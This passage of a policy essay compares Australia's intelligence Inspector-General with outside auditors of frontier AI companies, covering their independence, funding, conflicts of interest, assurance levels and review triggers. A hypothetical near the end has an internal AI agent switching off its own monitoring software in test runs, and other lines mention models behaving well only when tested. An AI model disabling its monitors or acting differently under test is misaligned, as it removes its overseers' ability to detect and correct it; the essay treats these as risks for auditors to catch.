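The office is in the Attorney-General's portfolio, which is awkward because the Attorney-General approves ASIO's warrants, and the Inspector-General mostly cannot examine those approvals. The Attorney-General also grants the Inspector-General leave and appoints an acting Inspector-General when the post is vacant. The prime minister must consult the Leader of the Opposition about acting appointments too. The ban on appointing recent agency chiefs appears only in the section on permanent appointments, so it is unclear whether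 it covers acting ones.

Reappointment is a more ordinary weakness, because an Inspector-General who wants a second term needs the approval of a government whose agencies the office has been criticising. Australia protects some of its other watchdogs better. The Auditor-General, who audits government departments, serves a single ten-year term and cannot be reappointed. A parliamentary committee must approve the appointment, and an Auditor-General can be removed for misbehaviour only if both houses request it. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about most of the government, has the same protection against removal. The IGIS Act gives parliament no vote on the appointment or dismissal of an Inspector-General.

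These weaknesses have mattered little so far, and no Australian government appears to have tried to dismiss an Inspector-General. Two other countries with similar offices show what can happen when a government turns against its inspector-general.

### The American dismissals

Inspectors general in the United States work inside federal departments and agencies, where they look for waste, fraud and illegality. The president appoints those in the Cabinet departments with the Senate's approval, and they have no fixed term. The president may dismiss them for almost any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 law, a detailed explanation.

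On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without giving Congress the required notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge, found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The total dismissed has since risen to nearly 20, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The administration also withheld funding from the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government.

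The average Cabinet department's inspector-general office also lost 19 percent of its size between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse 2026) describes a fall in the number of reports over the same period. The dismissals probably do not explain all of these declines, since the administration was cutting staff in most of the government. The number of reports is also a crude measure, because one report on a serious abuse can matter more than ten on travel expenses.

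One acting inspector general said in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to do the work, because of the government's focus on fraud. The remark may be sincere, but an inspector general whose job depends on the president takes a much bigger risk by investigating a Cabinet secretary than by investigating fraud, where the culprits are often outside the government.

The Australian rules give stronger formal protection because they list the permissible grounds for dismissal, while the American law only requires an explanation. In the American case, a judge found that the president had broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but they did not get their jobs back. A law that protects an AI auditor from dismissal would therefore need to say what happens after an unlawful dismissal, for example that the auditor stays in office until a court has ruled.

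### The South African suspension

South Africa makes appointment harder than either country does. Its constitution requires the National Assembly to approve the president's choice of Inspector-General of Intelligence by a two-thirds majority. By law, the president can remove the inspector-general only on certain grounds, such as misconduct or incapacity, but can suspend them while a parliamentary committee investigates.

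President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended the Inspector-General, Imtiaz Fazel, in 2025 over alleged misconduct. Singh (2026) reports in *Probe into IGI alleged misconduct stalled, as secret-fund millions remain without scrutiny* that the investigation had made little or no progress by the end of August 2026. Fazel was still fighting the case in court and in parliament. By then, the intelligence services' secret-fund spending, which Singh puts at more than a billion rand, had gone without proper oversight for more than a year.

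Fazel may have done something wrong, but an unfinished investigation has had much the same effect as a dismissal, and the government has not had to prove anything. The two-thirds vote did nothing to prevent this because it safeguards only the appointment.

Fazel also lost the security clearance required to read the files the job depends on. Singh reports that a letter from Fazel to parliament in June 2026 raised new questions about the role of Nicoc, the committee through which the country's intelligence services coordinate their work. The people he was reviewing may therefore have helped disqualify him, but the allegation remains unresolved. For years the office's money also came through the budget of the State Security Agency, one of the services it oversees.

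AI companies can switch off embedded evaluators' badges and accounts without formally ending their contracts. A contract that promises a year of access gives evaluators little protection if the security team can suspend their accounts indefinitely over a suspected breach. The company does need some power to suspend access, because evaluators can leak secrets too. A sensible rule might let it suspend one person immediately but require it to admit a replacement within days and explain the suspension to somebody outside the company.

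### Who chooses and pays the AI auditors

| Overseer | Who makes the choice | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector-General | The government, after consulting the Leader of the Opposition | Parliament | The government, on grounds listed in the Act |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, subject to any contract |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, subject to any contract |
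| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must then find another auditor |

Anthropic seems uncomfortable paying its own evaluator. Its announcement about Accenture acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), so it pays Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

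Accenture could afford to lose the contract, so the money is less likely to buy a good opinion than its size suggests. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, less than a third of one percent of Accenture's yearly revenue of about $70 billion.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help large organisations use Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc adds that no other customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale. Accenture makes money by installing Claude for its clients, so if its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe and said so publicly, they would hurt their colleagues' sales as well as Anthropic's.

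Financial auditors once had a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. No similar federal rule covers AI evaluators. The Illinois ban on financial interests between developer and auditor would not obviously rule out an auditor that was also one of the developer's biggest customers.

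METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations, although it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. METR has disclosed that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where many people have worked together or live in the same few neighbourhoods. Intelligence overseers have the same difficulty, since people who understand a spy agency have usually worked for one or closely with one.

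An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still want to be invited back. METR can work at Anthropic only while Anthropic gives it access, and donors who fund embedded evaluation would presumably be less interested in an evaluator that no company would admit. The pressure may be greater at OpenAI because the pilots there are so short. An Inspector-General has to think about reappointment once in five years, but Transluce, which has only six weeks, could already be hoping for another invitation while it writes up its findings.

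Short pilots make sense while nobody knows how to run such an assessment, but they would be a bad permanent arrangement. A 2006 European directive on company audits offers a better model. It allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting methods. A law on AI audits could copy this rule almost word for word, so that a developer could not end an audit because it disagreed with the auditor about how dangerous a model was. This would give a private auditor protection similar to the Inspector-General's.

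A compulsory fee on frontier AI developers, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, could fund the audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues want to imitate, gets its money from such a fee on listed companies and brokers, so a company that dislikes an inspection still has to pay. A fee on AI developers would provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants, but it would have to be high enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources, even when they have good access.

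### The evaluators' own rules

The people who do this work have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and several people from METR and Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

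- Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions.
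- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

Accenture's agreement seems to fail the condition about other business, since 30,000 trained staff and a joint business group appear significant. Nothing suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, so it may well meet the condition on pay. Some of the signatories have an interest in how strict the rule on other business is. A ban would exclude most big consulting firms and leave more of the work to specialised nonprofits, including several that belong to the Forum. The rule is still reasonable, and Congress reached much the same conclusion about accountants after Enron.

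The protection from lawsuits and the promise of continued funding requested in the letter are close to what the Inspector-General has by statute. A company that ignored these requests would suffer some embarrassment, but no evaluator could sue it for doing so.

The Forum also has a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to 4 December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish with their findings. Among other things, evaluators must confirm that the developer did not control them and disclose whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

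Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, doubts that any of this makes its members independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and evaluators. Rich people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund the evaluators. Many of these charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Staff move among all three kinds of organisation. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously worked for OpenAI and for one of the charities. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil company shareholders had funded the groups that inspect oil companies.

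To judge whether this matters, Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict, and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the funding of the whole field fails this test, even if no individual has behaved badly.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason for concern. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. But those manufacturers were funding studies of their own products, while a donor who holds AI shares and gives to a charity that funds METR is several steps further removed. Many of these donors also give because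 they think AI is dangerous, so they may bias evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards praise.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) checks the standard for gaps and finds several.

The clearest concerns timing. The checklist has a question about people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but none about people who left the developer last month or are hoping to join it next month. Scientific journals routinely cover this. PNAS, for example, treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the four years before an author submitted a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

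- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company shortly before it went public. The checklist still had "No" as the answer on simultaneous employment, which was correct.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A former OpenAI consultant, whom the company lists as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o, later helped to write an evaluation of the same model for Transluce.

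The METR job talks are the most troubling of the three cases, because the evaluator's future salary could have depended on pleasing Anthropic. Disclosure partly worked, since Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's assessment. The specific question in AEF-1 missed them, but METR apparently took AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts to cover them. None of the three cases shows that anyone changed a finding, but readers cannot check whether anyone did. That is why journals and courts usually look at the conflict itself without waiting for proof of bias. METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment, just as a judge in the same position would have had to step aside.

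Another gap is that AEF-1 rules out evaluators that the assessed developer controls, but does not expressly rule out those that a rival controls. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any shares Anthropic still holds. Since Goodfire is there to help, not to grade, the greater danger may be that a company partly owned by a competitor learns how OpenAI trains its models.

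Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can do nothing about an evaluator's hope of being asked back. That is true, but it would be true of any policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosing this hope would tell people only what they already assumed. Only giving evaluators longer terms, or having someone other than the company invite them, would change the incentive.

Regulators have started to consider these questions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be. Unlike the Forum, the EU could eventually make its answers binding.

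### A public body without protection

Moving the work into government would solve some of these problems, since a public body does not need a company's money. The US Commerce Department already has a small AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its recent history suggests that a public body also needs the Inspector-General's other protections.

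In October 2026 the government was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

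In November the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the story, describes the centre as an independent division of the department. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

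Some of this may have innocent reasons. A White House official told The Information about problems with coordination, and a president is entitled to know what federal scientists have learned about a dangerous technology. Australian ministers also receive the Inspector-General's reports, but from somebody who has a fixed term and whom they cannot easily dismiss. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has much less freedom to bring the White House unwelcome news about a company it favours, or to resist pressure to find fault with one it dislikes.

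The FRONTIER Act would send the verifiers' reports to an Under Secretary in the same department. Congress could try to protect that official with a fixed term and a list of grounds for dismissal, as in Australia, but the courts might not allow it. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of an independent agency because it limited the president's control of the executive branch. Private verifiers would be safer from dismissal because the president does not employ them, but they would still need a licence from the Commerce Department, which an administration might be able to withdraw.

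## The standard an auditor judges by

Even an auditor whom nobody can dismiss for an unwelcome finding needs a standard to judge conduct by. The IGIS Act gives the Inspector-General several tests, and the intelligence agencies have had almost forty years to learn how the office applies them. An auditor of AI developers would start with a few new laws, some voluntary standards and the companies' own promises.

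### Law, ministerial directions and human rights

The legality test covers Commonwealth, state and territory law. Inspectors check, for example, whether a warrant existed, whether it had expired and whether it covered what the agency did. IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the office's account of its own work, describes a more basic failure. ASIO discovered that one state's law prohibited certain kinds of surveillance without a warrant, and that it had breached that law in a number of operations there. ASIO stopped those operations, along with similar ones in a second state, and reported itself.

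Agencies must also follow directions and guidelines from their ministers, which can be more detailed than a statute. The Attorney-General's guidelines for ASIO require it to review every ongoing investigation at least once a year. In 2024–25 ASIO told the office that it had carried out three of these reviews late, and the office agreed that this breached the guidelines. The published finding covers only the missed deadlines, not whether the investigations were worth continuing.

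The human rights test can apply to conduct that breaks no Australian statute. Jessup gives the example of an agency using intelligence that a foreign partner obtained by means inconsistent with human rights. The Act takes its list of rights from international agreements such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The Inspector-General can also examine whether an agency's procedures for acting lawfully and properly are effective and appropriate. This is useful when each mistake looks innocent by itself. After three incidents in ASD's interception work, inspectors reviewed them together. They accepted that human error might explain each one, but thought the repetition showed ASD needed better processes and systems.

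### Recognising impropriety

The IGIS Act has never defined propriety. Jessup could find no comparable use of the word in other Commonwealth legislation, where it mostly appears in rules about who is "fit and proper" to work in banking or insurance, and about decency in films and publications. Justice Hope used the word repeatedly and with confidence. Jessup suggests its meaning may have seemed too obvious in the 1980s to need explaining.

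Jessup does not define propriety either, because whether an activity is proper depends on the context. Jessup thinks experienced inspectors seldom have trouble noticing when an activity is improper. Lawyers call this the elephant test, since an elephant is hard to describe but easy to recognise.

The office's findings from 2024–25 give a better idea of what the word means in practice:

- ASIS stopped giving priority to an operation that the Foreign Minister had authorised. It then missed the legal deadline for a final report to the minister, which was a legality finding. The office made two propriety findings about the same incident: staff had not told the head of ASIS that the grounds for the authorisation no longer existed, and ASIS had not sent the minister the six-monthly reports it had agreed to.
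- In a yearly inspection of one class of ASIS activities, the office raised a propriety concern about a failure to follow internal policy. It also found a record-keeping error, which it did not consider serious enough to count.
- ASIO had committed itself to the Australian Human Rights Commission's framework for preventing sexual harassment at work. The office made a propriety finding about how far ASIO met expectations under four of the framework's seven standards.
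- ONI broke its own privacy policy 18 times in minor, administrative ways. The office made no propriety finding.

Breaking an internal rule isn't always improper. Inspectors seem to care more about whether the breach kept someone from knowing or deciding something important. They also apply standards from outside the agency, at least when the agency has accepted them.

Such a loose test is tolerable partly because failing it has few consequences. A propriety finding leads to a recommendation, which the agency or its minister can reject. If a company faced a fine of $1 million for "impropriety", its lawyers would object that the company could not have known what the word required, and a court might well agree. An AI auditor could still use the test in a report that carried no automatic penalty.

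The Inspector-General's staff also have more experience to draw on. They work in teams that specialise in particular agencies, and they can compare a new case with decades of old ones, while AI auditors have hardly any. A former bank examiner and a former AI researcher might honestly disagree about whether it is careless to leave a new agent running unsupervised overnight. Publishing findings, even in outline, would help auditors develop a shared sense of what is acceptable.

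### What the office leaves to others

The office refuses to second-guess an agency's operational judgement because, as Jessup explains, inspectors do not claim to know the agencies' work better than the agencies do. It can also leave that question to ONI, whose statutory functions include evaluating how effective the intelligence agencies are. The office's other limit is that it refuses to approve operations in advance, which keeps it free to judge them afterwards.

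An Inspector-General can make both refusals and still talk with the agency. The agency may tell the Inspector-General what it intends to do, or discuss whether a proposed change would satisfy an earlier recommendation. Margaret Stone, a former Inspector-General, has argued for closer collaboration. Jessup finds her case persuasive but treats the matter as one of individual judgement and style.

Some of ASIO's riskiest work takes place in "special intelligence operations", in which the Attorney-General authorises ASIO to do things that would otherwise be unlawful. The law also requires ASIO to notify the Inspector-General as soon as practicable after the authorisation, and according to IGIS it did so within 24 hours every time in 2024–25. The Inspector-General therefore learns of an operation near its start but does not approve it.

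Propriety is harder to separate from operational judgement. In New Zealand, which has a similar office, the NZ Herald reported a dispute over a group warrant used to spy on a small number of people who might have been plotting a terrorist attack. The Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, thought using the warrant might not have been lawful or proper. The security service replied that it would have been "irresponsible" not to use all its powers. Horsley was applying a legal standard to the same decision that the service was defending as an operational choice.

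Australian inspectors can limit such arguments by checking that ASIO recorded its reasons for thinking an intrusion was proportionate to the threat. They can then tell whether somebody considered proportionality without having to judge it again themselves.

### What would take the place of these tests

Both countries' overseers have applied their tests to AI, but only to its use by intelligence agencies. New Zealand's main intelligence statute does not expressly mention AI, so its Inspector-General treats AI's risks as possible problems of legality or propriety. The Inspector-General's *Public report Part 2 Review report of the agencies use of AI* covers how the agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, and how they check their own compliance.

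*Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) took a similar approach to six Australian agencies. Between January and April 2024, Jessup's office sent them written questions and followed up where necessary. It found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. The agencies used AI mainly to help analysts make sense of large amounts of data, and none let it make decisions autonomously. Jessup recommended that they keep improving their governance and make their systems easier to audit, especially if they gave AI more autonomy.

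An auditor can learn from written questions whether an agency has an ethics board and an approval process, but not whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. This limit mattered less for the tools the agencies had in 2024 than it would for the agents that frontier developers now run on their own systems.

The legality test would cover less of a developer's work than it does of a spy agency's. The new AI laws mostly require companies to disclose their plans, follow them and report serious incidents. They contain little about how to make a model safe, so an auditor would have to find most of the standard elsewhere.

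The obvious standard is the company's own published safety framework. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. It is fairly specific, and a company has little reason to object to being held to its own promises.

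A developer's framework does much the same job as the Attorney-General's guidelines for ASIO, but ASIO does not write its own guidelines. The Attorney-General issued the current version in March 2025 after an independent review and suggestions from the Inspector-General's office. A developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be defensible, but an auditor who checked only against the current text would report full compliance before and after any such adjustment.

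A government agency's rules can also change after inspectors raise concerns. Inspectors twice raised concerns about a DIO programme, including that some of its activities might be outside DIO's mandate. DIO's response included an amendment to the mandate to cover those activities, a new policy and better documentation, and the inspectors' office accepted that this dealt with its concerns. But DIO could not change the mandate on its own, because it comes from the Minister for Defence. An AI auditor should at least judge a company by the version of its rules in force at the time, and report every later change that weakened them.

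Frameworks also omit some risks. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks they want auditors to cover into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They found that company policies fully covered only information security. The laws in California and New York do not cover the fourth category at all. A company could therefore comply with both its framework and those laws even if its chatbot made some users seriously ill.

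Industry standards could fill some of these gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published early best practices. A shared standard is harder for any one company to weaken, but the members are unlikely to adopt a rule that most of them would break. Its main use might be the same as that of the Human Rights Commission's framework for ASIO. If most developers block agents from accessing the software that monitors them, an auditor can reasonably ask why one company does not, even if that company never promised to.

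The remaining standard is the auditor's own judgement of risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, not just confirm that a company applied the ones it had picked. An Inspector-General would find this uncomfortable, because an auditor who does this comes close to claiming to know the work as well as the company does.

### How confident an auditor can be

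Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities within an audit. Verification means checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, which the auditor then compares with the company's own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Checking a warrant is mostly verification, while deciding whether a company's safeguards are good enough is evaluation. A company's claims can therefore all be true even if its safeguards are poor.

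Either activity can be quick or thorough, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
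| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that make earlier findings out of date | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
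| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels measure the auditor's confidence and not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were terrible.

The levels also limit what an auditor may claim. After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its approval process for one release. The auditor would need to reach AAL-3 to say that there had been no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is for readers who assume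 that the company will cheat if it can.

Brundage and colleagues think that audits of frontier developers should begin at AAL-1, and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. They estimate, very uncertainly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if investment started soon.

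By length alone, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would fit AAL-1 and Apollo's four months might fit AAL-2. AAL-3 would require assessors to be able to examine whatever they like, and neither of these can. Each is examining a particular question, so even an excellent report would support only a narrow conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues warn of an "abstraction error", in which the auditor is right about the thing it examined but people draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an audit might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but leave unexamined an internal tool with far wider permissions. Components that are safe individually can also become dangerous in combination. This is less of a problem for the Inspector-General, whose office inspects each agency year after year and can examine what earlier inspections did not cover.

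### Second-guessing a judgement about risk

The Inspector-General can leave operational judgement alone because the law has settled many of the hardest questions. Parliament has decided what ASIO may do with a warrant, the Attorney-General decides whether to grant one, and ONI evaluates how well the agencies perform. When a developer decides that a model is safe enough to use, usually no statute sets the acceptable level of risk and no minister approves the decision. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own process could give a clean report on a reckless decision, provided it was carefully documented.

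The argument from expertise is also weaker for frontier AI. The Inspector-General's staff do not run spies overseas as part of their job, but outside evaluators test frontier models for a living, and some have designed tests that the developers use. The evaluators know less than the company about how it trained a particular model, but giving them access can correct much of that.

Auditors still have good reasons to be restrained about replacing the company's judgment with their own. Nobody can calculate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and well-informed people give very different estimates, so an auditor's estimate may be no better than the company's. If the auditor's opinion replaced the company's, an auditor who thought AI development should stop could fail every model, and a complacent one could pass them all. The company could also blame the auditor when things went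 wrong.

A sensible compromise is for the auditor to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, rather than what they would have decided themselves. METR did this when it found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate but did not conclude that the risk was high. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is somewhat similar, in that auditors at AAL-2 check most or all parts of a company's "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. This is still second-guessing, but the company can answer it with better evidence, which it could not do if the auditor merely had a different hunch.

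So the first of Jessup's limits would apply only in part. An auditor needs to judge whether the company has good grounds for calling the model safe, but not whether the model is worth building or will make money.

The refusal to approve things in advance is easier to keep. AI companies do have more reason than intelligence agencies to want an opinion beforehand, because they cannot recall a stolen model. But an auditor can test a model before release and report its findings without declaring the model safe, leaving the release decision to the company. If a law made release depend on the auditor's approval, a different organisation should review the auditor's decision later. A company could copy ASIO's practice by notifying the auditor within a day of switching on a new internal agent.

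### An agent that starts too early

Suppose a large developer's published framework requires its safety team to review any new AI agent before the agent may change code on the company's internal systems. On 3 March, a research manager with a deadline lets a new agent start making changes. The safety team finishes its review on 20 March, and the agent passes. By then the agent has made about 4,000 changes, none of which seems to have caused harm. An outside auditor notices that the agent was given access 17 days before the review was finished.

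Under a legality test, the auditor would compare the two dates and ask whether any law obliged the company to keep its promise. California requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the company has probably broken the law there. It might argue that the framework applied only to "deployment" and that this was a trial, but the strength of that argument would depend on the framework's exact wording. In Illinois, where the coming audits will check for substantial compliance, one late review might not matter much. A developer too small for these laws to cover probably wouldn't have violated a statute by breaking its promise.

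ASIO had a similar lapse in 2024–25, when an officer without the necessary authority approved an investigation of three entities. After discovering the error, ASIO reviewed the reasons for the investigation and obtained approval at the right level. The Inspector-General's office agreed that the original approval breached the guidelines and was satisfied with the remedy. An auditor who applied only the legality test would probably treat the AI company the same way, since the review did eventually happen.

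Under the propriety test, the auditor would ask why the agent started early and who knew. If the manager had never heard of the rule, the company has a training problem. If the manager knew about it, told the engineers to ignore it and put 2 March on the review form, the problem is much more serious, even though the agent behaved in the same way. The auditor would also ask whether anyone told the executive responsible for safety. If the company had deleted the rule on 2 March and restored it on 21 March, it might have complied with its framework every day, but most inspectors would easily recognise that it had acted improperly.

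For a risk assessment, the auditor would look at what the agent could have done in those 17 days. Suppose its permissions covered the software the company uses to monitor its agents. The auditor checks the 4,000 changes and finds nothing wrong. The auditor then runs the agent 200 times in a copy of the system, on tasks that would be easier with the monitor switched off. The agent switches it off in three runs. The safety team had missed this because its review never gave the agent access to the monitor.

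This is the most important finding, and it has little to do with the missed deadline, because the agent would still have passed a review held on time and received the same permissions. The Inspector-General's power to examine procedures comes closest to catching such a problem, but it covers procedures for keeping an agency lawful and proper, not for keeping a machine under control. Starting early would have been just as much a breach if the agent had worked only on an isolated copy of the code, but it would have posed almost no danger.

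How much of this an auditor would discover depends on the level of assurance. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company provides and might see only a completed review form. An auditor at AAL-2 would find the gap if it chose to examine this agent and compared the form with the system's logs. An auditor at AAL-3 should have seen the agent start on 3 March and could have asked about the review that afternoon.

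## What starts a review: own-motion inquiries, inspections and disclosures by staff

Something has to lead an auditor to a review form before they can compare it with a system log. At the Inspector-General's office, a routine inspection, a minister, a member of the public, an agency that admits a mistake, or an agency employee may prompt a review. An embedded evaluator at an AI company mostly examines subjects the company agreed to beforehand, so they have fewer ways to learn of questions the company would not welcome.

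The figures below are for the year to June 2025 and come from IGIS.

| Route | Who starts it | Must the office act? | Use in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-motion inquiry | The Inspector-General | No | Two opened into ASIO |
| Requested inquiry | The prime minister, the Attorney-General, the responsible minister or, now, a parliamentary committee | Yes, if the prime minister asks | No requests from ministers |
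| Complaint | The public, including agency staff | Yes, unless an exception applies | 64 received |
| Inspection | The Inspector-General, usually on a yearly programme | No | 74 completed |
| Self-report | The agency | In practice it reviews each one | 42 received |
| Public interest disclosure | Current and former officials | Yes, with some exceptions | 5 passed on for investigation |

### Inquiries by choice and by request

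The Inspector-General can open an inquiry without anyone's consent. One of the two own-motion inquiries into ASIO began in June 2025 and concerns a special intelligence operation. ASIO must notify the office of these operations, so the Inspector-General could learn of this one without a complaint or a leak.

The office can also return to a subject. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into how several agencies were using one type of interception warrant. It had held an inquiry on the same topic in 2022–23, but could not check whether the agencies had met some of their deadlines because those deadlines had not yet passed. Transluce, which has six weeks at OpenAI, can make a second visit only if OpenAI agrees.

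Ministers can ask for an inquiry too. In December 2010 Julia Gillard asked the office to examine what Australian agencies had known and done about Mamdouh Habib, an Australian whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. But ministers seldom have reason to invite criticism of their own agencies, and none requested an inquiry in 2024–25. IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) adds the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security to those who can request one. The committee includes opposition members, who have more reason to ask.

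### Complaints

The Inspector-General has less choice about complaints, and must inquire into any that fall within the office's functions unless an exception in the IGIS Act applies. Anyone may complain about ASIO. But as Jessup explains, only Australian citizens and permanent residents may complain about ASIS, ASD, AGO, DIO or ONI, which excludes most of the people ASIS and ASD spy on.

The exceptions are wide. The Inspector-General may decline to inquire if the complainant had known about the matter for more than 12 months, if the complaint is frivolous, vexatious or not in good faith, or if an inquiry is "not warranted" in all the circumstances. Other exceptions cover matters that a court or tribunal could review, and staff grievances that the agency's own procedures can handle. The office closed 41 complaints in 2024–25, 38 of them solely because an inquiry was not warranted. The only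 complaint it closed solely as frivolous, vexatious or not in good faith alleged that ONI had used AI in its job advertisements and that the advertisements contained many errors.

So the duty to inquire rarely leads to a full inquiry, though the office usually asks some questions. In response to the 64 complaints it received that year, the office began 34 preliminary inquiries and one full inquiry, which covered eight related complaints. It took neither step on the other 22, though it was still considering 14 of them when the year ended.

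A preliminary inquiry helps the Inspector-General decide whether a full one is needed. If somebody believes that ASIO is following them, for example, the office's staff talk to ASIO, look for any records about the person and see whether there is anything to investigate. The Inspector-General cannot compel an agency to produce documents at this stage. Jessup says that agencies almost always open their records anyway, and that if an agency head refused, the Inspector-General might have to start a full inquiry, which carries powers to compel.

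Agencies therefore cooperate knowing the consequences of refusing. In 2024–25, five preliminary inquiries ended in written reports, containing 20 recommendations in total.

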